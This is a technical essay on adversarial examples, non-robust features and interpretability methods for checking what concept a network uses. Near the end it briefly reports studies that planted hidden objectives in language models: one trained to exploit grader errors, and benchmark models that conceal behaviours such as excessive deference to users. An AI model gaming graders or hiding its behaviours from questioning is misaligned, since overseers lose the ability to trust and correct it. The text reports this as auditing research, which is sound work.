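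Suppose the direction for "gibbon" overlaps by 0.05 with each of 400 other features. An ordinary picture might activate five of them at strength 1. Some raise the "gibbon" activation and others lower it, so together they typically change it by about 0.1, which the network can ignore by applying a threshold. An attacker can instead activate all 400 at strength 0.05, each with the sign that raises the "gibbon" activation. The total is 400 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 1, as much as a real gibbon would produce. The change looks like noise to a person because it consists of traces of hundreds of unrelated features.

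Gorton and Lewis tested this in small networks that had to compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer, the networks stored more of them in superposition and generally became easier to attack. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist attacks, reduced the number of features per unit.

The experiments on ResNet-18, a real image network, could test only whether robustness affects superposition, not the reverse, because nobody knows how to set the amount of superposition in such a network. Sparse autoencoders, tools that try to separate a layer's activity into individual features, reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained networks more accurately than that of normally trained ones, which suggests that their features overlap less. A strong attack also activated 2.8 times as many features in the last stage as clean images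 did.

Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that these measures are indirect and that other causes may contribute. For example, a network with more features may give an attacker more *useful* features to reverse, whether or not they overlap. Superposition must also explain why attacks transfer between networks, which would require the networks to overlap their features in similar ways. The experiments on ResNet-18 don't test whether they do.

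### A check with an ensemble

Engineers who find an adversarial example for their own model can ask which weakness it exploits. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, turn Nakkiran's idea into a measurement:

1. Train several more copies of the model (they used four) with the same data and settings but different random seeds.
2. Average the copies' output probabilities for the original picture x, and again for the altered picture x′.
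3. Calculate the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two averages, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ.
4. Divide it by ρ, the average distance between ordinary pictures of the original class and ordinary pictures of the class that the attack produced.

With f̃ for the averaged output, the score is

JS_Δ = JS(f̃(x), f̃(x′)) / ρ.

A score near 1 means the other copies also respond to the altered picture as if it showed something else, so the attack has probably changed features they all use. A score near 0 means the attack exploits a fault in one copy. For example, if there are two classes and the attack lowers the probability the copies give the correct one from 95% to 90%, the score is about 0.1.

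To test this interpretation, Crawford and colleagues applied the same kinds of random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes to the attacked pictures that they had used in training. Pictures from an ordinary attack kept the target label 95.1% of the time. Pictures made by Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time, and 85.7% of them went back to the original label. Networks trained on Nakkiran's non-transferring pictures also learned almost nothing about real ones. Their accuracy was 11.3% with random targets and 7.8% with fixed targets, compared with 62.0% and 33.4% for networks trained on ordinary attacks.

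The share of attacks that exploit faults rather than real features depends on how large a change the attacker may make. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10, where the limit applies to the change in each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. A successful attack counts as exploiting a fault if its score is below 0.10.

| Limit | Ordinary training: accuracy under attack | Ordinary training: attacks exploiting a fault | Adversarial training: accuracy under attack | Adversarial training: attacks exploiting a fault |
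|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | – | – |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

When only tiny changes are allowed, most successful attacks on an ordinary network exploit faults. At 8/255, almost all of them change shared features. The faults still exist at that size, since Crawford and colleagues could still make non-transferring examples at 16/255 that succeeded 98% of the time. An ordinary attack follows the steepest direction for lowering the loss for the target label, and when large enough changes are allowed, following that direction usually changes useful features.

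The check measures whether copies of a model share a weakness, which is not quite the same as whether the weakness comes from a real feature. Copies with the same architecture and training data might all have the same fault, which the check would count as a feature. It would also count a useful feature as a fault if only one copy learned it. Crawford and colleagues expect the check to fail where results vary a lot between training runs. They describe the two kinds of weakness as ends of a continuous range.

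They also used it to investigate a puzzle about robustified data. At a limit of 8/255, their adversarially trained network classified 61.6% of attacked pictures correctly, but a network trained normally on a robustified set classified only 2.0% correctly. (This limit is harsher than the one Ilyas and colleagues used. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives a total length of about 1.7, compared with their limit of 0.5.) Only 9.6% of the successful attacks on the network trained on robustified data scored below 0.10. One might expect more if, as Li and colleagues had suspected, robust features alone do not make a model robust, since the remaining weakness might then consist of faults.

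Crawford and colleagues infer that the network had learned non-robust features again. To confirm this, they used the network to filter the data a second time, and the new pictures resembled those filtered through an ordinary network. Their explanation is that a robust feature can contain several non-robust ones, as a cow's outline contains many small edges, and a network can learn these without learning the robust feature. So even if a training set is built to contain only certain features, a network trained on it may learn others.

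### Non-robust features in unaltered photographs

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) claim in *Natural Jammers* that non-robust features mislead networks on ordinary photographs as well as under attack. If so, these features matter even to designers who expect no attacks. The researchers compared an ordinary ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures. Only the adversarially trained network was right on 4.28% of the pictures, and only the ordinary one was right on 10.00%. They attribute the ordinary network's errors on the 4.28% to non-robust features that indicate the wrong class, which they call natural jammers.

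Removing the finest detail from the 2,140 affected pictures (4.28%) let the ordinary network classify 31.8% of them correctly. The same filter lowered its accuracy from 100% to 85.1% on pictures that both networks had classified correctly. When Zhang and colleagues transplanted fine detail from a misclassified picture onto another picture, the network gave the second picture the first one's wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. They conclude that the detail misleads the network only in combination with the layout of its own picture. Cropping 2% from the edges removed 738 pictures from the affected group and added 873 others.

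Much of this would also happen if the pictures were borderline cases. Any two networks make somewhat different mistakes. As described earlier, two copies of ResNet-50 that differ only in their random seed disagree on 16% of ordinary ImageNet photographs. The pictures were selected so that the ordinary network got all 2,140 wrong, so any change to them could only raise its accuracy. A slight crop would also move borderline pictures in and out of the group. Comparing two *ordinary* networks in the same way would show how much of the effect is due to robustness.

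The comparison shows why ordinary training favours non-robust features. The ordinary network classified 76.1% of the pictures correctly, and the adversarially trained one 70.4%. Non-robust features may do some harm on unaltered photographs, but a network that gives them up seems to lose more accuracy than it gains, at least on the training distribution.

### Whether a lower loss or more data would help

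More data helps against accidental patterns, because a pattern that appears by chance in 10,000 pictures is unlikely to hold in a million. Lowering the training loss further can make the problem worse, as it did for the black and white pictures with wrong labels, where the remedy was to stop training early.

Useful non-robust features, by contrast, are part of the training distribution. More pictures from the same source would let a network estimate them more accurately and make its reliance on them better justified. Crawford and colleagues directly compared the two problems. They trained a network with *sharpness-aware minimisation*, which lowers the loss under the worst small change to the network's weights instead of its inputs. At a limit of 1/255, the share of successful attacks that exploited faults fell from 64.3% to 27.8%, and accuracy under attack rose from 66.5% to 79.1%. But the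 average length of change needed to alter shared features stayed at 0.38, whereas adversarial training raised it to 1.61. A designer can therefore repair many of a network's faults without making its features any more like the ones people use.

If superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, minimising training loss may not remove them. A network of limited size predicts well by storing many features in few units, so a lower loss may come from more overlap between features. Gorton and Lewis conclude that a robust network would have to give up some of this capacity. A larger network has more room to space its features apart, but training could fill that room with additional features instead.

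Some people see adversarial examples as a case of distribution shift. On this view, more data helps if it includes pictures where the pattern the model relies on fails, just as photos of cows away from grass help a model that identifies cows by the grass. But people can't see the patterns that adversarial examples exploit, so they can't deliberately photograph exceptions to them.

### What people see in the perturbations

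People can perhaps see some of what adversarial examples exploit. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) gave each of ten networks a layer that blurs the picture as the eye does, then made adversarial changes that fooled all ten at once. They showed the pictures to 38 people for 63 or 71 milliseconds and asked them to choose between two labels, such as "cat" and "dog".

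Two controls help separate the effect of the adversarial pattern from the effect of poorer picture quality. In one, the researchers turned the pattern upside down before adding it, which degrades the picture about as much but should destroy the pattern's meaning. In the other, the picture showed neither of the two options people could choose, for instance an aeroplane altered towards "dog", so any effect would show in which wrong answer they chose. The researchers also left out pictures with large lawns, since almost all of these were photographs of dogs and people might have used the grass as a clue. Elsayed and colleagues report that the changes influenced people's choices. *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*, a later paper discussed below, gives the loss of accuracy as about 10%.

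These changes were much larger than usual, up to 32 out of 255 in each pixel value (40 when the picture showed neither option), and people could notice them on the screen. With unlimited time, people still saw the original animal. The experiment therefore supports the modest conclusion that changes which fool many networks at once contain something that human vision also responds to at first glance.

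Buckner describes a different approach by Zhou and Firestone, who showed people images made to fool networks, many of them meaningless to a human viewer, and asked which label a computer would give. People guessed the computer's label well above chance for most images. Zhou and Firestone suggest that networks model what things *look like* to people but cannot distinguish this from what things are. However, guessing a computer's label from a list is easier than seeing the object it names, and Ilyas and colleagues studied imperceptible changes to images rather than nonsense images.

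*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) reports that ordinary attacks, without the special measures that Elsayed and colleagues took, produce changes containing features that people can identify. If that holds generally, the boundary between robust features that people see and non-robust ones that they don't is less sharp than the definitions suggest.

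### Alien features and artefacts

A pattern can predict the labels of new pictures without being a property of the things in them. Buckner proposes a third category between signal and noise, the *artefact*, which arises from the way an instrument or a brain processes its input. A lens flare in a photograph shows where the light came from, but there was no flare in the scene. In the Gibbs phenomenon, a sum of smooth waves used to approximate a sudden jump in a signal overshoots next to the jump. The overshoot accurately marks where the jump is but misrepresents the signal's height. Buckner also describes a cycling route in Germany where sunlight flickering through one stretch of forest reliably gave him a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. He could have used the aura to predict that he was in that stretch of forest, even though it was not a property of the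 forest.

Other patterns may be real even though people can't perceive them. Many birds have an extra type of colour-sensitive cell and see strong contrasts in plumage that looks plain to us. Someone who dismissed those contrasts because people can't see them would fail to understand how the birds choose their mates. Similarly, our inability to see a non-robust feature doesn't prove that it is an artefact.

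Buckner suggests three ways to tell real features from faults in the model. Researchers can classify the features and trace each type to the design choices that produce it. Engineers did this with the checkerboard patterns that image-generating networks once left in their pictures, tracing them to a particular setting and learning to reduce them. Researchers can also check whether very different methods find the same feature, or test whether the feature can be used to change things in the world.

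The experiments in this section are already part of the second test. Crawford and colleagues vary only the random seed, so an artefact of the architecture would pass their check. Li and colleagues vary the whole training method, and the non-robust features mostly fail, although for the reasons given above a real but faint pattern might fail too. The test by intervention is harder to apply to a classifier, because an udder is a good sign of a cow even though painting udders on a horse does not produce one. Buckner allows that the test may be too strict for some sciences. He also notes that what counts as an artefact depends on the purpose, and gives the example of the director J. J. Abrams, who deliberately put lens flares into his *Star Trek* film.

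The philosopher Florian Boge calls a part of a network a *functional concept proxy* if it gives the network an ability like one that a concept gives people, whether or not the network understands anything. Some proxies may stand in for properties that no researcher has a concept of. Boge names the resulting difficulty after Clever Hans, a horse who seemed to do arithmetic but was watching his questioner for cues. An "actually smart Hans" would instead succeed by tracking something real that scientists could not identify.

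How much this matters to designers depends on what defines the concept they want the model to learn. A biopsy settles whether a patient has a tumour, so it is acceptable for a detector to use a feature people wouldn't recognise, as long as biopsies keep confirming its answers, including on scanners it was not trained on. Whether an image shows a cow depends on what people would say after a good look. If a change people can't see makes the detector label a cow as a horse, the detector is wrong by that standard, even if the pattern it used does distinguish most cows from most horses.

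## Looking for the concept inside the network

Tests of a network's outputs can only cover the pictures that somebody thought to collect. Engineers can also record the activity of every unit inside the network, change it, and see how the output changes. The weakest claim this can support is that the concept can be read from the activity. A stronger claim is that the output is sensitive to the concept, and the strongest is that the network uses the concept to produce its output. Only the strongest comes close to meeting both of Freiesleben's conditions, coactivation and a functional role.

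### Reading the concept with a probe

Researchers train a probe to predict the labels of examples from the activity they produce in one layer, leaving the network unchanged. High accuracy on new examples shows that the layer contains information about the label. But if the layer preserves everything about the input, a powerful probe could learn the task by itself, and its accuracy would reveal little about the network.

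Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to detect this. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activity of an early language model called ELMo. They then gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech that stayed the same in all sentences, so "cat" might always count as a verb. Nothing in ELMo's training encouraged it to learn these categories, so a probe could succeed at this *control task* only by recognising each word and memorising its category. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

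| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The probe with 1,000 hidden units memorised random categories almost as well as it predicted real ones, so its 97.3% accuracy on the real ones is weak evidence about ELMo. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity, the gap between its accuracy on real and random categories, was higher on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). The first layer may have scored slightly higher on accuracy because it makes individual words easier to recognise.

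Other researchers have criticised the control task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the task gives "love" only one category, although the word can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence. The paper argues that the task therefore rewards pure memorising and doesn't resemble language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.5% on the control task and was the least selective in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, although another test had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't contribute to success on random labels. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the representations. The message is shorter when the labels follow a regularity that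 is easy to extract than when the categories have to be memorised.

For a cow detector, the more serious problem is that a selective probe can still detect the wrong concept. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the target property. But if the probe's training pictures show cows only on grass, the probe can detect grass instead and still be highly selective, because grass is a regular pattern in the pictures, unlike random labels.

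A better control preserves the link between the suspected shortcut and the labels but removes every other link. For example, *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict which internal states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning would lead to success when transplanted into another run. States from early steps succeeded more often, so a probe could have done well just by detecting a state's position. The control probes were therefore trained on labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average AUC margin of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other. For the cow detector, the equivalent is to shuffle the "cow" labels among pictures with the same background.

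### Matching single units to concepts

Some researchers look for units that already match a concept, so that they don't have to train a probe. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, did this in four steps:

1. Take pictures in which people have marked the area that each concept occupies.
2. For each unit, find the level of activity that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the pictures.
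3. Mark the areas where the unit exceeds that level.
4. Divide the area that the unit and the concept share by the total area that either of them covers.

The result is the *intersection over union*, which is 1 for a perfect match. The researchers counted a unit as a detector for its best-matching concept if this score was above 0.04.

Freiesleben is impressed by the story but not by the numbers. Even the best matches shown reach only about 30%, and he considers the 4% threshold surprisingly low. In ResNet, the network with the most detectors, only a small fraction of units pass the threshold, and about three-quarters of the concepts match no unit. Other concepts match many units, up to 37 for "airplane".

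The scores are low partly because of the method. Suppose cows cover 5% of the picture area. A unit that exceeds its level at 0.5% of positions, all of them on cows, can score at most 0.5/5 = 10%. A unit with no relation to cows would score about 0.5% by chance, so a score of 4% is almost nine times the chance level. Freiesleben says that the threshold is given without further explanation, but Bau and colleagues report that changing it alters the number of detectors without changing how the networks rank.

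A unit with a low score can still carry a good deal of information. Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, describe a unit whose overlap with aeroplanes was 9.0%. The network had been trained to recognise scenes such as airfields, without any labels for objects. On a different collection of pictures, a threshold on this unit's activity separated aeroplanes from other objects with a balanced accuracy of 85.6%. That is impressive for one unit but far from having the concept. Aeroplanes make up two of the collection's 1,000 classes, so if the unit misses aeroplanes at the same rate as it mistakes other objects for them, only about 1% of the pictures that exceed the threshold would show an aeroplane.

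The 2017 study mixed the activity of 256 units by a random rotation to test whether the matches depended on the units themselves. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, even though a network could compute the same answers from the rotated activity. Concepts therefore tend to match single units, but a network can perform well without such matches, so failing to find a cow unit doesn't show that the network lacks the concept of a cow.

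Olah, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, defend the more ambitious view that networks contain meaningful features, that understandable circuits connect these features, and that similar ones appear in different networks. Their best example is units that detect curves. *Curve Detectors* reports that every vision model its researchers had explored in detail contains such units. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, worked out from the weights how a network builds these units, then set the weights of an artificial version by hand. The handmade units behaved much like the originals.

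Rebuilding a detector is much better evidence than a partial overlap, because it tests an explanation of how the detector works. But curves, unlike cows, have a simple geometrical definition, so success with curves is only limited evidence that the same approach would work with cows. Freiesleben also shows three images that researchers generated to activate a single unit as strongly as possible. People may see cat heads in one, car fronts in another and bee bodies in the third.

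### Splitting activity into rarely active features

A *sparse autoencoder* tries to separate such mixtures, which can result from superposition. It approximates a layer's activity x as

x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ,

where b is a constant, each dᵢ is a direction and fᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i. Training lowers the error of the approximation while keeping most strengths at zero. One autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B, a language model, has 131,072 features. Researchers work out what a feature stands for by looking at the inputs that activate it most. The autoencoder has a training loss of its own, and a low one no more guarantees that its features are the intended concepts than it does for any other model.

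Sparse autoencoders are attractive because nobody has to name the concepts in advance. Researchers who applied them to the image network InceptionV1 found curve detectors that earlier researchers had missed when they examined single units. Lee and colleagues note that the method may also help find mislabelled examples in a data set.

Plain probes usually do better than probes on autoencoder features when the concept already has a name. In a comparison by Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), which Fomin cites, probes on autoencoder features did worse than probes on the original activity in 98% of settings across 113 tasks. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported similarly disappointing results in detecting harmful requests and gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. When Fomin held out whole data sets to test his own attack detectors, they had an AUC of 0.838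 with autoencoder features and 0.912 with the original activity. The two kinds of detector used different layers, but that probably doesn't explain the gap, since the original activity worked about as well at either layer. Some loss is expected because the autoencoder's approximation discards information that no probe can recover.

Fomin also found that the features themselves can be shortcuts. He retrained the detector with each data set left out in turn, divided each feature's new weight by its original weight, and took the feature's lowest ratio. If a feature's weight falls from 2.0 to 0.2 without the Enron emails, the ratio is 0.1, and most of the feature's weight depends on those emails. By this measure, 28% to 44% of the top features were shortcuts, depending on the model.

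The features a sparse autoencoder finds can also change with the data and the random seed. Lee and colleagues describe a feature connected with refusing requests. Researchers found it in chat-formatted text, but it did not carry over to web text. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders on the same activity from a Llama model, changing only the seed, and found that just 30% of the features were shared. An engineer should train several autoencoders and distrust features that appear in only one. Even then, a sparse autoencoder is more useful for suggesting shortcuts that nobody had listed than for checking whether a network has a variable for cows.

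### Measuring sensitivity to a concept

*Concept activation vectors* go a step beyond reading out a concept by measuring whether it can influence the answer. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, used them to test, for example, how much stripes matter to a network's recognition of zebras:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
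2. Record the activity f(x) of one layer for each picture.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets. The concept activation vector v is the direction perpendicular to its boundary, pointing towards the striped pictures.
4. For each picture of a zebra, calculate how fast the network's "zebra" score h rises as the activity moves along v. This sensitivity is S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v.
5. Calculate the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive.
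6. Repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures, and test whether the share differs reliably from one half.

The repetition matters because even a meaningless set of pictures produces a vector. In one layer, dots at first seemed important for zebras but failed the test. Kim and colleagues used only 30 pictures per concept to find that arms mattered more than other concepts to a network's recognition of dumb-bells. However, the final share counts only the sign of the effect, so a concept that raises the score slightly in every picture gets the highest possible result.

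A more serious error comes from the choice of examples. Freiesleben describes a set of concept pictures in which the basketballs are the only orange objects. The vector could then represent orange instead of basketballs. Changing the random pictures 500 times would not reveal the mistake, because the basketballs are orange every time.

The result can be misleading, as the cow detector shows. Suppose one unit equals 1 when a picture contains a cow, another equals 1 when it contains grass, and the "cow" score is five times the grass unit's value, so the cow unit has no effect. If every concept picture shows a cow on grass and every comparison picture shows neither, the vector points equally towards both units, so v = (0.71, 0.71). The sensitivity is then 5 × 0.71 ≈ 3.5 for every picture, and "cow" appears to matter as much as any concept could.

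The problem can be fixed by using sets in which half the cow pictures and half the comparison pictures have grass. The vector is then close to (1, 0) and the sensitivity is close to zero. Small errors tilt the vector slightly towards grass in some runs and away from it in others, so the test shows no consistent effect.

Even with well-chosen examples, the method describes how the network responds to a small artificial change in its activity. It doesn't show that ordinary pictures of cows change the activity in that way, or that the network would fail without the concept.

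### Removing what the network is supposed to use

The simplest way to test whether a network uses a unit is *ablation*, in which researchers set the unit to zero and measure what the network can no longer do. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed a unit that responded to beds from a network that recognised 365 kinds of place. Overall accuracy fell only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but it fell by 23 points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points.

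Freiesleben's figure of about 8% for the average loss in a class comes from these experiments. He treats the waterfall as an extreme case and infers that removing all 37 aeroplane units would probably do little harm to ResNet's detection of aeroplanes. Freiesleben and König likewise argue that removing a unit that supposedly represents wings makes little or no difference to how a network classifies birds.

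However, a group of units may have a large effect even when each unit alone has a small one. Zhou and colleagues found that removing the ten most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class by more than 40 points on average, while removing random units made a negligible difference. In 2020, Bau and colleagues removed units from a layer of 512 and measured how well the network could tell ski resorts from all other scenes, where guessing would give 50% accuracy.

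| Units removed | Accuracy for ski resorts | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4% | 53.3% |
| 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| The other 492 | 77.7% | 2.1% |

The four most important units matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. Across all 365 classes, removing the 20 most important units for a class lowered accuracy on that class to an average of 53.0%.

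This weakens Freiesleben's argument from small effects but doesn't refute his conclusion. The researchers chose units by their importance for a kind of scene, not by their match with a concept, so they didn't remove all the aeroplane units. Accuracy also falls to 50% whenever the network stops answering "ski resort", even if it can still detect snow. Removing a detector for right-facing heads and necks from InceptionV1 had a more specific effect, causing the network to misclassify animals facing right.

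Ablation can make units seem less or more important to a concept than they are. If 37 units do the same job, removing one may change nothing even though the network relies on all of them. Setting many units to zero may put the network in a state that no picture would produce, so that it fails for reasons unrelated to the concept.

### Swapping activity between pictures

Researchers can avoid setting activity to an unnatural zero by copying activity from another input instead. Suppose the detector correctly answers "cow" for a cow on a beach and "no cow" for an empty meadow, and a probe has found a direction that seems to represent "cow". The researchers rerun the beach picture, replacing the activity along that direction with its value from the meadow picture. If the direction represents the cow and the network relies on it, the answer should change to "no cow". If the direction represents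 grass and the network uses grass as evidence of cows, the swap should make "cow" more likely, because it adds grass.

Swapping values between a picture of a cow on pasture and one of an empty beach can't show whether those values represent the cow or the grass, because the pictures differ in both. As a further control, researchers can swap values between two pictures that both show cows, which should not change the network's answer.

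Swapping can still mislead researchers, as Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed in 2023. Suppose unit 1 is 1 for cows but nothing later in the network depends on it, while unit 2 strongly affects the answer but is 0 for every picture. A cow produces (1, 0) and a horse (0, 0). If researchers swap the cow's activity into the horse's along the direction midway between the two units, the horse's activity becomes (0.5, 0.5), which switches on unit 2 and changes the answer. The direction then looks like the network's cow variable, even though the network never uses it. Researchers can detect this by swapping each unit separately and checking whether the original swap pushed any unit outside its usual range.

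### Matching a network to an algorithm

*Causal abstraction* extends the swapping test from a single variable to a whole procedure. Atticus Geiger and colleagues applied it to neural networks in 2021. Researchers write down the algorithm they think a network follows, match each of the algorithm's variables to a part of the network, and make the same swaps in both. *Interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same answer.

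The car described earlier must stop for a pedestrian or a red light, but it learned to classify pedestrians as red lights. In the intended algorithm, copying the value of "pedestrian" from a picture with a person and a green light to a picture of an empty road changes the answer from "go" to "stop". In the faulty network, the pedestrian variable is off for both pictures, so copying it changes nothing. This difference reveals the fault even though the car has stopped correctly every time.

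Researchers seldom know in advance where a network keeps each variable, so they search for the match that gives the highest accuracy. This raises the same problem as a powerful probe. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter and colleagues proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, any network can be matched to any algorithm if the map between them can be arbitrarily complex. Roughly, if every input leaves the layer in a different state, a flexible map can sort those states by whatever variable the algorithm needs. It can then change the variable by picking another state that leads to the required answer. The map therefore performs the computation that the researchers attribute to the network. In one experiment, such maps reached 100% accuracy on a language task with randomly initialised networks that could not do the task.

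The most common reply is to allow only linear maps, on the hypothesis that networks store concepts as directions. This rules out the trivial matches, but the result then depends on the hypothesis. A network that stored a concept in a curved arrangement would fail the test even if it always used the concept. Geiger, Jacqueline Harding and Thomas Icard (2025) argue in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that questions about representation are best studied together with generalisation and prediction. On that approach, a match is more credible if it correctly predicts the effects of swaps on kinds of input not used in the search. Researchers can also repeat the search on an untrained network, as Sutter and colleagues did. If they find an equally good match there, the original match is no evidence of what training produced.

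### Planting a shortcut to test the methods

These methods are hard to judge on a network whose workings nobody knows, so researchers train networks with a known fault and check whether the methods find it. Kim and colleagues wrote captions on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. In some training sets the caption always named the object, and in others a random word replaced the correct name in a fixed share of pictures. The researchers then tested each network on pictures without captions to find out what it had learned to use.

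Concept activation vectors agreed closely with these tests. For cabs, the networks relied mainly on the image. For cucumbers, they relied on it more as the captions became less reliable. *Saliency maps*, which highlight the pixels that most influence an answer, were far less helpful. Fifty people used them to judge whether the image or the caption mattered more to the network. They were right only 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

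Kim and colleagues knew which shortcut to test for. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Julius Adebayo and colleagues (2022) examined the harder case, where the user doesn't know the shortcut beforehand. They planted signals such as a visible tag or a blurred background and tested three kinds of method: maps of influential pixels, concept activation, and rankings of the training examples that most influenced an answer. The methods were ineffective in this case, especially when the shortcut was hard to see, like the blur. Pixel maps also sometimes indicated a shortcut in networks that didn't use one. The absence of grass from such a map is therefore only weak evidence that the network ignores grass, and an engineer who does find a sign of it needs to confirm it with another test.

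In later studies, researchers planted unintended objectives in language models. In 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to exploit known errors in the automated graders that companies use in training, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and tests of the model's behaviour. The fourth team, which could only exchange messages with the model, failed. This shows that greater access helps, but the successful teams had several advantages at once, so one can't credit the autoencoders alone.

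*AuditBench* (2026) tests the methods on a larger scale, with 56 language models that each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to users, and don't admit to it when asked. An automated investigator did best with tools that work from outside by generating varied prompts. Tools that examine the network's activity sometimes helped, but tools that did well when tested alone often didn't make the investigator more successful. Evidently, looking inside can't replace cue-conflict tests, at least with the present tools. The faults in this study were also planted, and may be easier or harder to find than faults that arise by themselves.

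### Interpretation as a form of evaluation

In May 2026, Lee and colleagues argued that an interpretation can serve as an evaluation of a model if it meets three standards. It must be *falsifiable*, so that a specified result would prove it wrong; *reproducible*, so that it holds across repeated runs and different kinds of data; and *predictive*, so that it indicates how the model will behave in untried cases. They compare four common families of methods and judge that none meets all three standards. Probing comes closest, with a clear pass on reproducibility and a "maybe" on the other two, while sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility.

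Their main example is a translation model that gives "the doctor" a masculine form in Spanish. Suppose that all the doctors in its training data are men and all the men are doctors. A unit that controls the masculine form might respond to doctors or to men, and finding out which requires sentences that the training data lacks, about female doctors or men with other jobs. An interpretation therefore needs the same unusual cases as a test of the model's outputs. It also gives researchers a reason to collect particular cases and a way to check why the model handled them as it did.

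For the cow detector, an engineer could proceed as follows. The numbers are invented.

1. **Make a claim that could fail.** One direction in a chosen layer carries "cow", and the answer depends on it. If changing only the grass direction changes more than 5% of answers, the detector relies on grass too much.
2. **Collect pictures of all four combinations**, with and without cows and with and without grass, and keep some farms entirely for testing.
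3. **Train linear probes for cows and for grass.** The cow probe is right for 93% of test pictures. With the cow labels shuffled within each background, it is right for only 51%, so it doesn't merely read grass.
4. **Remove the cow direction** by setting it to its average value. The detector's accuracy falls from 90% to 58%. Removing a random direction lowers it only to 89%.
5. **Swap values between pictures.** Giving beach cows the cow value from empty meadows changes 72% of the answers. Giving pasture cows the grass value from beach cows changes 18%.
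6. **Check the procedure itself.** Repeat it on a copy trained with another seed, and on a copy deliberately trained with cows only on grass. If it doesn't report heavy reliance on grass in the second copy, a clean result for the real detector means little.
7. **Predict something new.** The detector uses a variable for cows, but with 18% of answers depending on grass, it fails the standard set at the start. It should therefore miss cows mostly where the animal is hard to see and there is no grass, such as cows half hidden by a fence in snow. The engineer photographs some, along with equally hidden cows on pasture. If the detector misses both equally often, the interpretation was wrong.

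## Writing the concept into the loss or the training data

The engineer in the last example found that 18% of the cow detector's answers depended on grass. Training the detector longer on the same pictures won't remove that dependence, because grass helps predict the labels and the ordinary loss doesn't penalise using it. The engineer has to change what training rewards, either by adding a term to the loss or by changing the training examples.

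### Predicting the concepts first

The most literal approach is to make the network name the concepts. In a *concept bottleneck model*, a first stage predicts a list of concepts that people have chosen, and a second stage predicts the label from those predictions alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained such models to grade arthritis in knee X-rays using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs, and to identify 200 bird species using 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The method needs concept labels for the training pictures as well as the usual labels. They compared three ways of training:

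- *Independent*: the first stage learns to predict the concepts, and the second learns to predict the label from the true concepts.
- *Sequential*: the first stage learns to predict the concepts, and the second then learns from the first stage's predictions.
- *Joint*: both stages learn together by lowering the label loss plus λ times the concept loss, where λ sets how much the concepts matter.

Naming the concepts did not reduce accuracy much. On the X-rays, graded from 0 to 3, the joint model had a root mean square error of 0.418, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. On the birds, the joint model mislabelled 19.9% of pictures, the independent model 24.0% and an ordinary network 17.5%. Users can correct the concepts before the second stage uses them. Replacing two predicted concepts with radiologists' values lowered the X-ray error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

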